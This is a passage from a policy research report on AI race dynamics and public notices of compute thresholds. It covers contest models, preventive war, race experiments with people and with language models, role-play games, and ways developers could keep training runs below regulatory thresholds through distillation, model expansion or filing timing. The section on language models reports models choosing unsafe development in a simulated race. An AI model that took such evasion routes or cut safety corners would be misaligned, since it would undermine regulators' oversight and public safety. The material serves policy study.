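Together, these effects can encourage or discourage a rival. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 50% chance that a new kind of model is feasible and, if it is, a 50% chance of building it before Alder. Birch's overall chance of winning is then 25%. Alder announces a milestone that proves the model is feasible. If Birch now puts its chance of winning at 40%, it has more reason to invest than before. If it puts that chance at 20%, it has less reason and may drop out (own example).

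In such a model, a compute notice would mainly discourage laggards because it provides little evidence of feasibility, whereas a capability declaration could encourage them.

In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, the probability of success and the time to completion both depend heavily on what the organiser discloses and when. The organiser can use intermediate prizes to spread news of progress. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu), by contrast, finds that an organiser often does better by hiding successes and sharing the prize than by announcing them and giving everything to the first to succeed. *Dynamic Development Contests* (Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan, 2024) derives an intermediate policy, in which the organiser immediately reveals each change in the competition with a probability that never falls and may rise over time.

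All three results depend on an organiser who controls the prizes and wants the project finished. A regulator worried about safety may want the reverse. A laggard's decision to give up hurts a contest organiser, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it would remove the pressure that makes the leader cut corners.

Competitors may also choose what to reveal. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can announce the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then use the solution too. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm announces an early success, keeps a later one secret in the hope that its rival will soon give up, and leaves if it hasn't succeeded after a certain time.

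A firm can therefore infer more from its rival's silence in the early period than in the later one. Suppose the firms initially see a 50% chance that the first stage is possible and, if it is, each would solve it after a year on average. After six months without success, a firm considering only its own work would lower its estimate to 38%. If it also knows that its rival would have announced a success, it should lower the estimate to 27% (own calculations). In the later period, the rival's silence is weaker evidence that the stage is impossible, because the rival may have succeeded without announcing it.

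A legal duty to disclose would remove the option of staying quiet. In Song and Zhao's model, the main drawback of disclosure is that it gives competitors the method, which a threshold notice doesn't do. A company might therefore object less to a notice than the firms in the model do to an announcement.

### When a rival might intervene

A competitor that fears losing a race might try to stop the leader by force. The best-developed models of such attacks are about nuclear weapons. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models one state that can invest in a weapons programme and another that observes the programme imperfectly. If the two states don't agree to end the programme, the observer attacks only when the weapon seems imminent.

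Waiting may spare the observer the losses of an attack, because the programme may stall. But the observer can't wait too long. In the model's appendix, Bas and Coe show that once the other state has the weapon, the observer always offers it terms it will accept, so no war occurs. An observer that learns of progress late may therefore miss its chance to attack, and one that overestimates progress may fight a mistaken war.

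Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the finding that a programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. A threshold notice is closer to evidence that a programme exists. It confirms that a developer can do large training runs, but an observer deciding whether to act would want to know how far the developer is from a dangerous capability.

Suppose an observer considers 10^27 FLOP the danger level and sees a notice that a developer's run has exceeded 10^26. If run sizes follow the Pareto distribution with α = 1, as assumed earlier, there is a 10% chance that the developer has already passed 10^27. If its runs grow fivefold a year, there is a 22% chance that it has passed 10^27 or will within six months (own calculations). If the observer wants to act only when the danger is close, acting on the notice alone would be a mistake most of the time.

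This calculation treats a quantity of compute as if it were a finished weapon. The nuclear model also assumes that the observer can recognise when the weapon is complete and can no longer attack after that. AI has no agreed point of completion, and a rival could keep adding capabilities after passing any particular level. Fudenberg and Koh nevertheless cite two recent proposals for preventive action in AI, in which the United States and China would sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

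Better information doesn't always make such conflicts less likely. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists improved intelligence among the policies that may discourage some potential nuclear states but encourage others. Elsewhere, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal either early in a programme or when it seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous because the state has more to give up. A state that expects a generous late offer therefore has a reason to refuse an early deal and continue its programme.

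A laboratory or government in that position might welcome a public notice that made it look close to success, since this could get it better terms in a deal. But the notice would be dangerous if the rival would rather attack than make a deal.

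## How do people behave in experiments when a rival pulls ahead?

People who fall behind in a laboratory race may take more risks, but the evidence is weak. A rival's latest move seems to matter more than the size of its lead. The players in the most relevant experiment knew far more than they would learn from a threshold notice, because they saw their rival's progress, last choice and accumulated risk. Programming contests and role-playing games provide some evidence about secrecy, but they don't isolate the effect of learning only that a rival has crossed a threshold.

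### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play competing technology companies. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. Games lasted nine rounds on average.

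The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned points each round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

At the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no setback and kept the points from each round.

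The table gives average earnings over nine rounds for players who never change their choice (own calculations).

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe earns more points whatever the rival does. At 60%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice. At 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe does best by finishing just behind. Choosing Safe once and then Unsafe eight times earns about 17 points, and the player faces no risk of a setback because they lose the race.

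After each round, the players saw both sides' choices, points, setback risk and total steps. They therefore knew how far ahead the rival was, which is the main thing a threshold notice leaves out.

The size of the risk made little difference. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that participants would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but the data didn't support this. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict who would choose Unsafe either.

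The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved. South Africans made up 69% of that group and only 23% of the 60% group (own calculations). The difference in choices could therefore partly reflect who took part, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

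### Falling behind or following the rival?

The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance. They estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe in one round depended on both players' previous choices and how far apart the players were. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% (own calculation). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind.

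This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in an otherwise identical analysis that left out the player's first choice in the game (p = 0.113). The effect also depended on the choices made just before. The table shows the results of the first analysis for each combination of those choices (own calculations).

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step behind |
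|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +34% |
| Safe | Unsafe | +8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | −16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −19% |

So players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, less likely to choose it again when they were behind. In a simpler analysis that estimated one effect for all four situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly, but not significantly, more often. One likely reason is that Unsafe choices move a player forward, so habitual risk-takers tend to get ahead. To separate the effect of position from the effect of players' habits, the researchers would have had to assign positions at random.

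The payment rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to fear. An Unsafe choice always earned 1.4 points more in that round, and a player who expected to lose could take the points without risking a setback. An AI company that loses a race could still suffer the consequences of its own carelessness.

The rival's last choice was a stronger predictor. In the simpler analysis, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time did so about 70% of the time after the rival had chosen it (own calculation). Some of this increase may reflect similarities within pairs that the analysis didn't account for. In the pre-registered analysis, which allowed pairs to differ in their general tendency to choose Unsafe, the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

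If people mainly copy what a rival does, a notice of large-scale training could matter less than news that the rival has skipped a safety test, because the notice doesn't show how carefully the company trained its model. Competitors might still treat the notice as a sign of haste, but this experiment can't show whether they would, because its players always knew which choice the rival had made.

### Language models playing the same race

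*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which Fernández Domingos and Han co-authored, compares the participants in their experiment with seven language models that played the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

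GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game followed one of two.

The models also differed in what they seemed to respond to. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each group's next choice, then measured how heavily the predictions relied on each piece of information. The table shows the share for the two pieces about the rival.

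| Players | Rival's last choice | Distance between players |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 7% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano | 4% | 44% |

For two of the three Gemini models, the maximum setback risk mattered most in predicting choices. This doesn't prove what caused a choice, but it suggests that replacing human participants with a language model could change what an experiment finds about how people behave when a rival pulls ahead, depending on which model the researcher picks.

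In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as inclined to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal has the same cause as the problem in the human data, which is that players who choose Unsafe more often are more likely to be in front.

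It is also unclear how well models follow the game. In a separate test, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the story around the same game shifted that model's rate of Unsafe choices by as much as 34 percentage points. The researchers didn't report this test for the seven models in the main comparison, so those models' choices may also partly reflect the wording.

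### When contestants can't see the leading solution

Evidence from real competitions concerns a different kind of secrecy. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examines how often people set new records in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1. One of its datasets covers 19 programming contests with 45,914 entries. In the earlier contests, everyone could see the leading programs and build on them immediately. The later contests hid programs for the first two days.

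Over equal periods, open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as closed ones. Earlier and later contests might have differed in other ways, such as problem difficulty. But records also came faster within the later contests once the organisers revealed the programs, which is better evidence because records usually become rarer as a contest goes on.

Yin and Wang think contestants speed up because they can make small improvements to the best program instead of trying to beat something they can't see. A threshold notice doesn't give rivals anything to improve, so the 2.3-fold difference is a better guide to what happens when a company releases a model's design or parameters than when its name appears on New York's list.

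Hiding solutions also favoured whoever was ahead. In closed data-science contests, the current record holder's rate of setting new records fell much more slowly than everyone else's. According to Yin and Wang's fitted formulas, the holder's rate drops by a third between the 100th and the 1,000th attempt, while the others' rate drops by 90% (own calculation). Part of the gap may reflect skill, since better contestants are more likely to hold the record.

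In all nine fields, including 385 AI tasks, the longer it had been since the last record, the longer the expected wait for the next one. This suggests that when progress has no deadline, each quiet month from a rival makes an advance in the next month less likely, although Yin and Wang counted time in attempts rather than months. In the earlier example, each quiet month made a crossing in the next month more likely because Alder was certain to cross a threshold within two years.

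### Role-playing a race between companies and governments

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the future of AI, comes closer to the situation of real developers. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, all teams commit to their actions before learning the others' choices, and they can keep research secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

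When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced kind of AI. In one, China and the Chinese company Tencent launched a cyberattack after learning that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was pursuing such a system. What they had learned was close to a yes-or-no fact, though the players would also have known a good deal about Alphabet from earlier turns.

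Secrecy didn't prevent conflict either. Teams routinely spied on one another, and theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together, at least one team often secretly broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of safety concerns, even though the facilitators nearly always offered that choice.

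The facilitators concluded that people who rely on public information probably have a flawed picture of AI progress, and that rules requiring disclosure, even if only to government officials, could be critical. But they didn't run the same scenario with and without disclosure. A game in which public research led to a race might have gone just as badly with secret research.

These games can show which responses players think of, but not how likely real companies are to choose them. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of many actions and wrote the paper. They had filled in standard reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Dice settled some outcomes, and the victory conditions encouraged competition. Many players worked in AI or were training to do so, which made them more knowledgeable than most volunteers, but the conference games drew on a community especially worried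 about AI risk.

### Testing a yes-or-no notice directly

None of these studies told players only that a rival had passed a milestone. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024), a theoretical paper, makes nearly the right comparison. A leader has already made one of the two breakthroughs needed to win and tends to put off work, while a chaser still needs both. The organiser either announces the chaser's first breakthrough immediately or reveals only the final result. In equilibrium, the chaser keeps working at least as long when its first breakthrough stays hidden as when it is announced. In the public version, a later deadline can keep the leader working longer.

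An experiment could use this comparison and have people play Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which the higher score (capability minus safety) wins. In each round, a computer would privately give each of two players a random capability between 0 and 1, and both would choose a safety level. The winner would receive a prize with a probability equal to their safety level, and the loser would get nothing. Players would then get a new opponent and a new capability.

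The researchers would assign participants at random to four groups:

| Group | What players learn about their rival before choosing |
|---|---|
| No news | Nothing |
| Notice | Whether its capability is above 0.5 |
| Empty notice | That its capability is above 0, which is always true |
| Full disclosure | Its exact capability |

The main test would compare the first two groups in rounds where both players are above 0.5. The extended race model predicts average safety of 0.375 without news and 0.125 with a notice (own calculations), and no difference between the groups when both players are below 0.5. If the empty notice also reduced safety, people would be reacting to the announcement itself, and even an unsurprising name on New York's list might make competitors less careful.

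A group with full disclosure would show whether hiding the size of the lead matters. In that group, leaders who know they are far ahead should act much more safely than those who know they are barely ahead. In the notice group, two players with the same capability and the same notice should behave alike, however far behind their rivals are.

A follow-up could test what dates add by using the longer game of Fernández Domingos and Han and promptly notifying players when a rival reached six steps. Players notified after round four could infer that the rival had chosen Unsafe every time, while those notified after round six could infer that it had done so at most once in the first five rounds (own calculation). To prevent this inference, the researchers would have to delay the notice by a random number of rounds.

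The main experiment would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the difference between the 10% and 90% groups in the original race. If 72% of recruits finished, as in that study, the researchers would have to recruit about 830 people (own calculations). Managers at AI companies would be more informative participants than volunteers playing for a few pounds, but recruiting 830 of them would be hard.

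## Can developers or lawmakers change what a notice gives away?

Developers and lawmakers can both change what a notice gives away. A developer can keep a model below a compute threshold by using methods that save training compute, and evidence from European stock markets suggests that some companies would change their plans to avoid a public notice. Public estimates of training compute are too rough to show whether any AI developer has done so. Lawmakers have more control. If lawmakers published crossings only once a quarter, rivals would lose nearly half of what they learn from a prompt notice, and if filings were confidential, rivals would lose all of it. Each step towards secrecy makes it harder for the public to check on regulators and for rivals to check on one another.

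### Staying below the threshold

Staying below the threshold appeals mainly to developers that would otherwise barely cross it. If Alder had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it could have avoided notifying the European Commission by cutting compute by about a fifth, to 9.5 × 10^24. The model would have been only slightly weaker, and Alder would also have avoided the safety duties that come with the systemic-risk presumption. Its actual run was 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so it would have had to cut more than 97% of the compute (own calculations).

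A rival that expects this behaviour should draw different conclusions from both a notice and the absence of one. Suppose Birch thinks a third company's run could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, equally likely at any point on a logarithmic scale, which gives it a 50% chance of crossing 10^25. Suppose also that half the companies that would have ended up between 1 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25 stop below the threshold instead. The chance of a notice then falls from 50% to 35%. If a notice appears, the chance that the run exceeded 1.5 × 10^25 is 59%, up from 42%. If none appears, there is a 23% chance that the company held back on purpose (own calculations).

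Some companies may not need to shrink the run, because the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. A company could estimate 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and send no notice, even if the true total was as high as 1.29 × 10^25 (own calculation).

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four other ways to save training compute without giving up capability. A developer can fine-tune a model that started below the threshold, reuse an existing model (for example, through distillation), expand a small trained model into a larger one instead of training the larger one from scratch, or let the model use more inference compute on each answer. The table applies the paper's estimates for the last three to a run just below the EU threshold (own calculations).

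| Route | Estimated effect | What a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP might match |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and other reuse | Up to 10 times less training compute | A run of up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less training compute | A run of 1.1 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute | About 100 times less training compute | A run of about 9 × 10^26 FLOP |

These figures are rough because they come from experiments that weren't meant to measure savings. The last route would also be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, though a company might accept the cost for its own research.

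Developers can no longer easily avoid a reporting threshold by leaving out fine-tuning compute. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that the American executive order didn't say whether this compute counted, and recommended counting it once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. That order has since lapsed, and both the EU and California include a developer's own later training in the total.

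Developers could still use distillation to avoid the threshold in the EU, where the large model's compute doesn't count toward the small one's. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, points out that this is possible because the Act regulates only what reaches the market. But in New York, if Alder trained a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, kept it private and sold only a distilled version, it would still have to register, provided it had enough revenue.

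If a developer files no notice, a rival can infer roughly the most compute its model could have been trained on, but little about the limit of the model's capability. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to correct for compute savings, for instance by allowing for a saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses a model. With that correction, rivals could infer less from a notice about a developer's chips and more about its model.

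Splitting a run is less attractive. A company could train two specialised models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each instead of one general model with 1.6 × 10^25, but neither would benefit from the full run's compute, and merging them later would bring the total back over the threshold. Combining projects is easier because the Commission expects only one notice for all the products a developer builds on one pre-training run.

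Small changes in a rule's wording can matter as much as anything developers do. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a forum post about the Commission's draft guidelines, describes a test under which a variant could count as a new model if it used more than a third of the original compute and changed the model's capabilities. Alder's extra reinforcement learning in the earlier example might have required a second notice under that test, but it doesn't require one under the final guidelines.

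### Choosing when to file

The EU's two-week period starts when a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, and a developer has some influence over when it knows. Alder could have approved only a first stage of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decided on the rest when that stage ended, around 5 February. Its notice would then have been due on 19 February instead of 24 January, a delay of only 26 days (own calculation). The Commission would have good grounds to object, because it asks for an estimate of training compute before pre-training, and a company that has reserved chips for six months would struggle to claim that it didn't know how it would use them.

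Filing early suits a company that wants attention. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute a company intends to use, so a start-up could announce a run of more than 10^26 operations, begin it, publish a framework and stop long before the threshold. Suppose Birch gives an unknown start-up a 10% chance of completing such a run, and thinks a company that would finish the run would announce it 90% of the time, and one that wouldn't would announce it 10% of the time. After the announcement, Birch should raise the chance to 50%. For an established laboratory that started at 80%, the same announcement would raise it to 97% (own calculations). Bluffing therefore most reduces what rivals can learn from newcomers' announcements, which would otherwise be the most informative.

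Companies that need capital also have an honest reason to publicise crossing the threshold. An investor might think a developer has a 50% chance of having crossed 10^26 FLOP. If 90% of developers that cross advertise it, silence lowers the investor's estimate to 9%. If only 20% do, silence lowers it only to 44% (own calculations). As more companies publicise their crossings, the quiet ones look weaker, and secrecy does more harm to a company that has crossed.

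A developer may also want its notice to discourage others from entering the market. A bare notice helps most with this when the developer has barely crossed the threshold, because rivals can't tell how far above it the developer is. A developer far above the threshold would do better to publish its compute or its test results.

### What investors do at a public threshold

Stock markets offer the best measured parallel. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply later. Under EU rules that took effect in November 2012, investors had to tell the regulator in confidence when a short position reached 0.2% of a company's share capital. At 0.5%, they had to publish their name and the size of the position by the next trading day. They had to report again at each further 0.1%.

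In *Flying Under the Radar*, Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2016) obtained both the public and the confidential reports for German shares from November 2012 to March 2015. They counted each open position once for every day it lasted, and 79% of these observations were below the public threshold. To look for investors avoiding disclosure, they focused on positions that were at their largest size to date, because an investor whose position had already been made public had little left to hide.

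| Size of position | Chance that the next change was an increase | Average time at this size, in trading days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.39% | 42% | 21.3 |
| 0.40–0.49%, just below the public threshold | 34% | 26.0 |
| 0.50–0.59% | 51% | 16.7 |

Investors just below the threshold waited longer and were less likely to increase their positions. This reluctance remained when the researchers compared different investors in the same stock on the same day, and one investor's positions in different stocks. It disappeared for positions that had once been larger, which is good evidence that publicity was the cause.

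The stocks chosen by investors who never disclosed a position fell further, which suggests that these investors were also better informed. In the published version, Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2021) conclude that the investors were protecting profitable strategies from competitors who might reverse-engineer them, and find no support for other explanations, such as fear that lenders would demand their shares back. The secrecy also slowed the spread of bad news. Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2019) found that a stock later underperformed by 1.0% to 1.4% a month when the threshold might have been holding an investor back.

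If AI developers behaved like this, a public list would tend to leave out the companies with the most unusual methods, which are the ones rivals would most like to know about.

It is harder to determine how other short sellers respond to a disclosure. In *Revealing shorts*, Jones, Reed and Waller (2014) collected 3,647 disclosed positions in 771 companies across 12 European countries. The chance that a new short seller would disclose a position in a given stock was 0.08% on an ordinary day and 0.24% if someone else had disclosed one in the previous week. More short sellers followed when a large fund disclosed.

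Total short selling in the stock didn't rise after a disclosure, even though the disclosures that followed look like copying. Jones and colleagues think the followers had probably reached the same conclusion independently, or already held large hidden positions and needed only a small increase to cross the reporting threshold. An AI developer that crosses a threshold soon after a rival may not be copying it either. If Birch crossed 10^26 FLOP a month after Alder's notice appeared, Birch had probably ordered the chips long before.

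The rules did make investors more cautious overall. Short selling in the affected stocks fell by 1.88% of shares outstanding when the rules came in. The published version, Jones, Reed and Waller (2016), adds that share prices became less informative. It found no sign that short sellers used disclosures to coordinate attacks on companies.

Some short sellers want to be noticed. Jones and colleagues found 29 cases in which short sellers disclosed a position that hadn't changed, which the rules didn't require. Share prices fell by about 0.8% over the two days around these disclosures, although this result was only weakly significant. *See it Say it Shorted* (2023) examines hedge funds that speak publicly about companies they have bet against. The funds' short positions peaked four days before the announcement, so they had finished building them before inviting others to follow. A developer might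 likewise secure its chips before publicising a large run.

The parallel with investors is weakest in how much each gives up by staying below the threshold. An investor can stop at 0.49% and put the rest of the money into another stock. A developer that holds its largest run at 10^25 FLOP while competitors train with fifty times as much compute can't make up the difference so easily. Investors also build positions in small steps from day to day, whereas developers usually decide the size of a training run in advance.

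Investors and developers also have different motives for staying below a threshold. Crossing 0.5% brought the investor little more than publicity, whereas a developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on safety duties and files a notice that is kept confidential. If models did cluster just below that threshold, their developers would more likely be avoiding those duties than hiding from rivals.

### Is there any bunching near the AI thresholds?

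If developers were avoiding 10^25 FLOP, there should be a gap just above it and a cluster just below. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list shows no gap. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates, six fall between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Pareto distribution fitted earlier to the list would predict about five (own calculations). One of the six, Inflection-2.5, is there only because Epoch AI assumed that it used at least as much compute as the model before it.

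The list can't show a cluster just below the threshold, because it gives figures only for models above it. Epoch AI does describe a few models as just under the threshold, including Llama-3 70B and Meta's video model Movie Gen. But its estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would hide any cluster. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily appear anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 (own calculation). The list also ends before the EU's duty to notify began in August 2025, so most of these developers had little legal reason to stay below the threshold.

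Even less evidence is available at 10^26 FLOP, where the estimates for the two nearest models, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, are disputed or speculative.

The German study succeeded because the regulator held exact figures both above and below the threshold for public disclosure. The Commission automatically receives compute figures only for models above 10^25 FLOP. To test whether developers are avoiding that threshold, it would have to collect figures starting at a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP.

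### What lawmakers could publish instead

Britain has already reduced what its short-selling notices reveal. In its response to the UK government's *Short Selling Regulation Review*, the Treasury chose to publish totals instead of individual positions. Companies and investors had told the government that the 0.5% threshold deterred larger positions, according to Linklaters' *Draft law draws outline of future UK short selling regime*. They disagreed about whether naming investors did more good than harm. CMS's *Short Selling Regulation Review* reports that some complained of copycats, while others valued the information for managing risk and for contact between companies and investors.

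The UK's new short selling rules took effect on 13 July 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, now adds up all reported short positions of 0.2% or more in each company and publishes the total without names, according to its *Changes to the UK Short Selling Regime*. The public total includes smaller positions than before, but HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes new rules on short selling* notes that listed companies see less of who is betting against them.

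Lawmakers could redesign AI notices in several ways. The table uses the earlier example, in which Birch knows that Alder will cross the threshold within two years and a prompt, dated notice gives Birch 5.7 bits of information.

| Choice | What Birch still learns | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Nothing, unless it leaks | Any way to check who has filed |
| Publication six months later, with the date | 5.7 bits, but late | The chance to respond during training |
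| Quarterly batches, without dates | 3 bits | Up to three months |
| Threshold that moves with the frontier | 5.7 bits, if the run is still near the frontier | Notices about older but capable models |
| One status per company | At most 5.7 bits, for the first crossing only | A record of individual models |

Confidential filing protects trade secrets best. It also removes one motive for staying below the threshold, since a developer that fears only its competitors loses nothing by filing. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has filed or whether the regulator has acted. Publishing a total without names, as in Britain, would restore some public oversight. Suppose five developers, including Birch and Alder, are each independently 50% likely to cross in a given year. The total would give Birch an average of about 0.22 bits of information about whether Alder crossed, compared with one bit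 from a named notice (own calculation). A total of zero or five would still reveal whether each company had crossed. Journalists and legislators could compare the total with public estimates, though they wouldn't know which company to question.

A fixed six-month delay mainly protects the current run, which has usually finished by the time the delay ends. Rivals then learn the exact date the developer crossed the threshold and can still use it to work out the developer's growth rate or training cadence. The delay also weakens any agreement to slow down. In the earlier example of a broken agreement, Alder's runs were 3.7 times as large as Birch's when a prompt notice exposed the breach. With a six-month delay, they would be 5.9 times as large (own calculation).

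Quarterly batching would permanently blur the date. Two years contain eight quarters, and log2 8 is 3, so Birch would learn 3 bits instead of 5.7. Half-yearly batches would leave 2 bits and yearly batches 1. Rivals could still often tell who crossed first. Alder crossed 10^26 FLOP in mid-March and Birch on 1 June, so they would appear in consecutive quarterly batches, and a reader could conclude only that Alder was ahead by between a day and six months. Two crossings that far apart would fall in the same quarter about one time in six (own calculations). The public would lose little, because three months is short compared with the time a model stays in use. In the example of the broken agreement, the extra wait would let Alder's runs grow to at most 4.7 times the size of Birch's before anyone found out (own calculation).

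A moving threshold reduces the number of notices but keeps each one informative. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, while the numbers above the fixed thresholds keep climbing. A notice about the leader would give rivals 0.29 bits of information on average if their estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten. A notice about a company thought to be right at the threshold would give them a full bit, every year (own calculations). Rivals would therefore learn most about the companies trying to catch up.

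Changing the threshold could also reveal information. If a regulator raised it to 3 × 10^26 FLOP after a confidential filing, everyone would know that somebody had trained a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Lawmakers could avoid this by raising the threshold on a schedule announced years ahead. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission change its threshold.

The argument against raising the threshold is that a model doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have effectively lowered the threshold over time. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have covered any model expected to perform at least as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, smaller and smaller training runs would have qualified, and rivals could have inferred from a notice that a model was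 expected to meet a fixed standard of capability.

Company-level status, as in New York, reveals the least over time of the public options. If Alder did four large runs in two years, each in a different two-week window, prompt notices for all four would give Birch about 18 bits of information, while a single listing would give it no more than 5.7 (own calculation). Regulators can still supervise everything a listed company does, including models it never releases, which is an advantage over rules for individual models. But rivals can't use the list to verify restraint.

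All five choices share that weakness to some degree, because a developer that stops has nothing to report. Lawmakers could require each listed developer to state every quarter whether it had started a run above 10^27 FLOP or planned to start one within six months. The lapsed American rule would have required much the same, but in private. Birch could then learn within about three months that Alder had no such plans, instead of waiting up to 20 months for a crossing that never came. The statements would need an independent audit, since a developer that secretly broke an agreement would presumably lie about its plans too. The statements would also give competitors up to six months' warning of every large run that went ahead, more than any current law gives.
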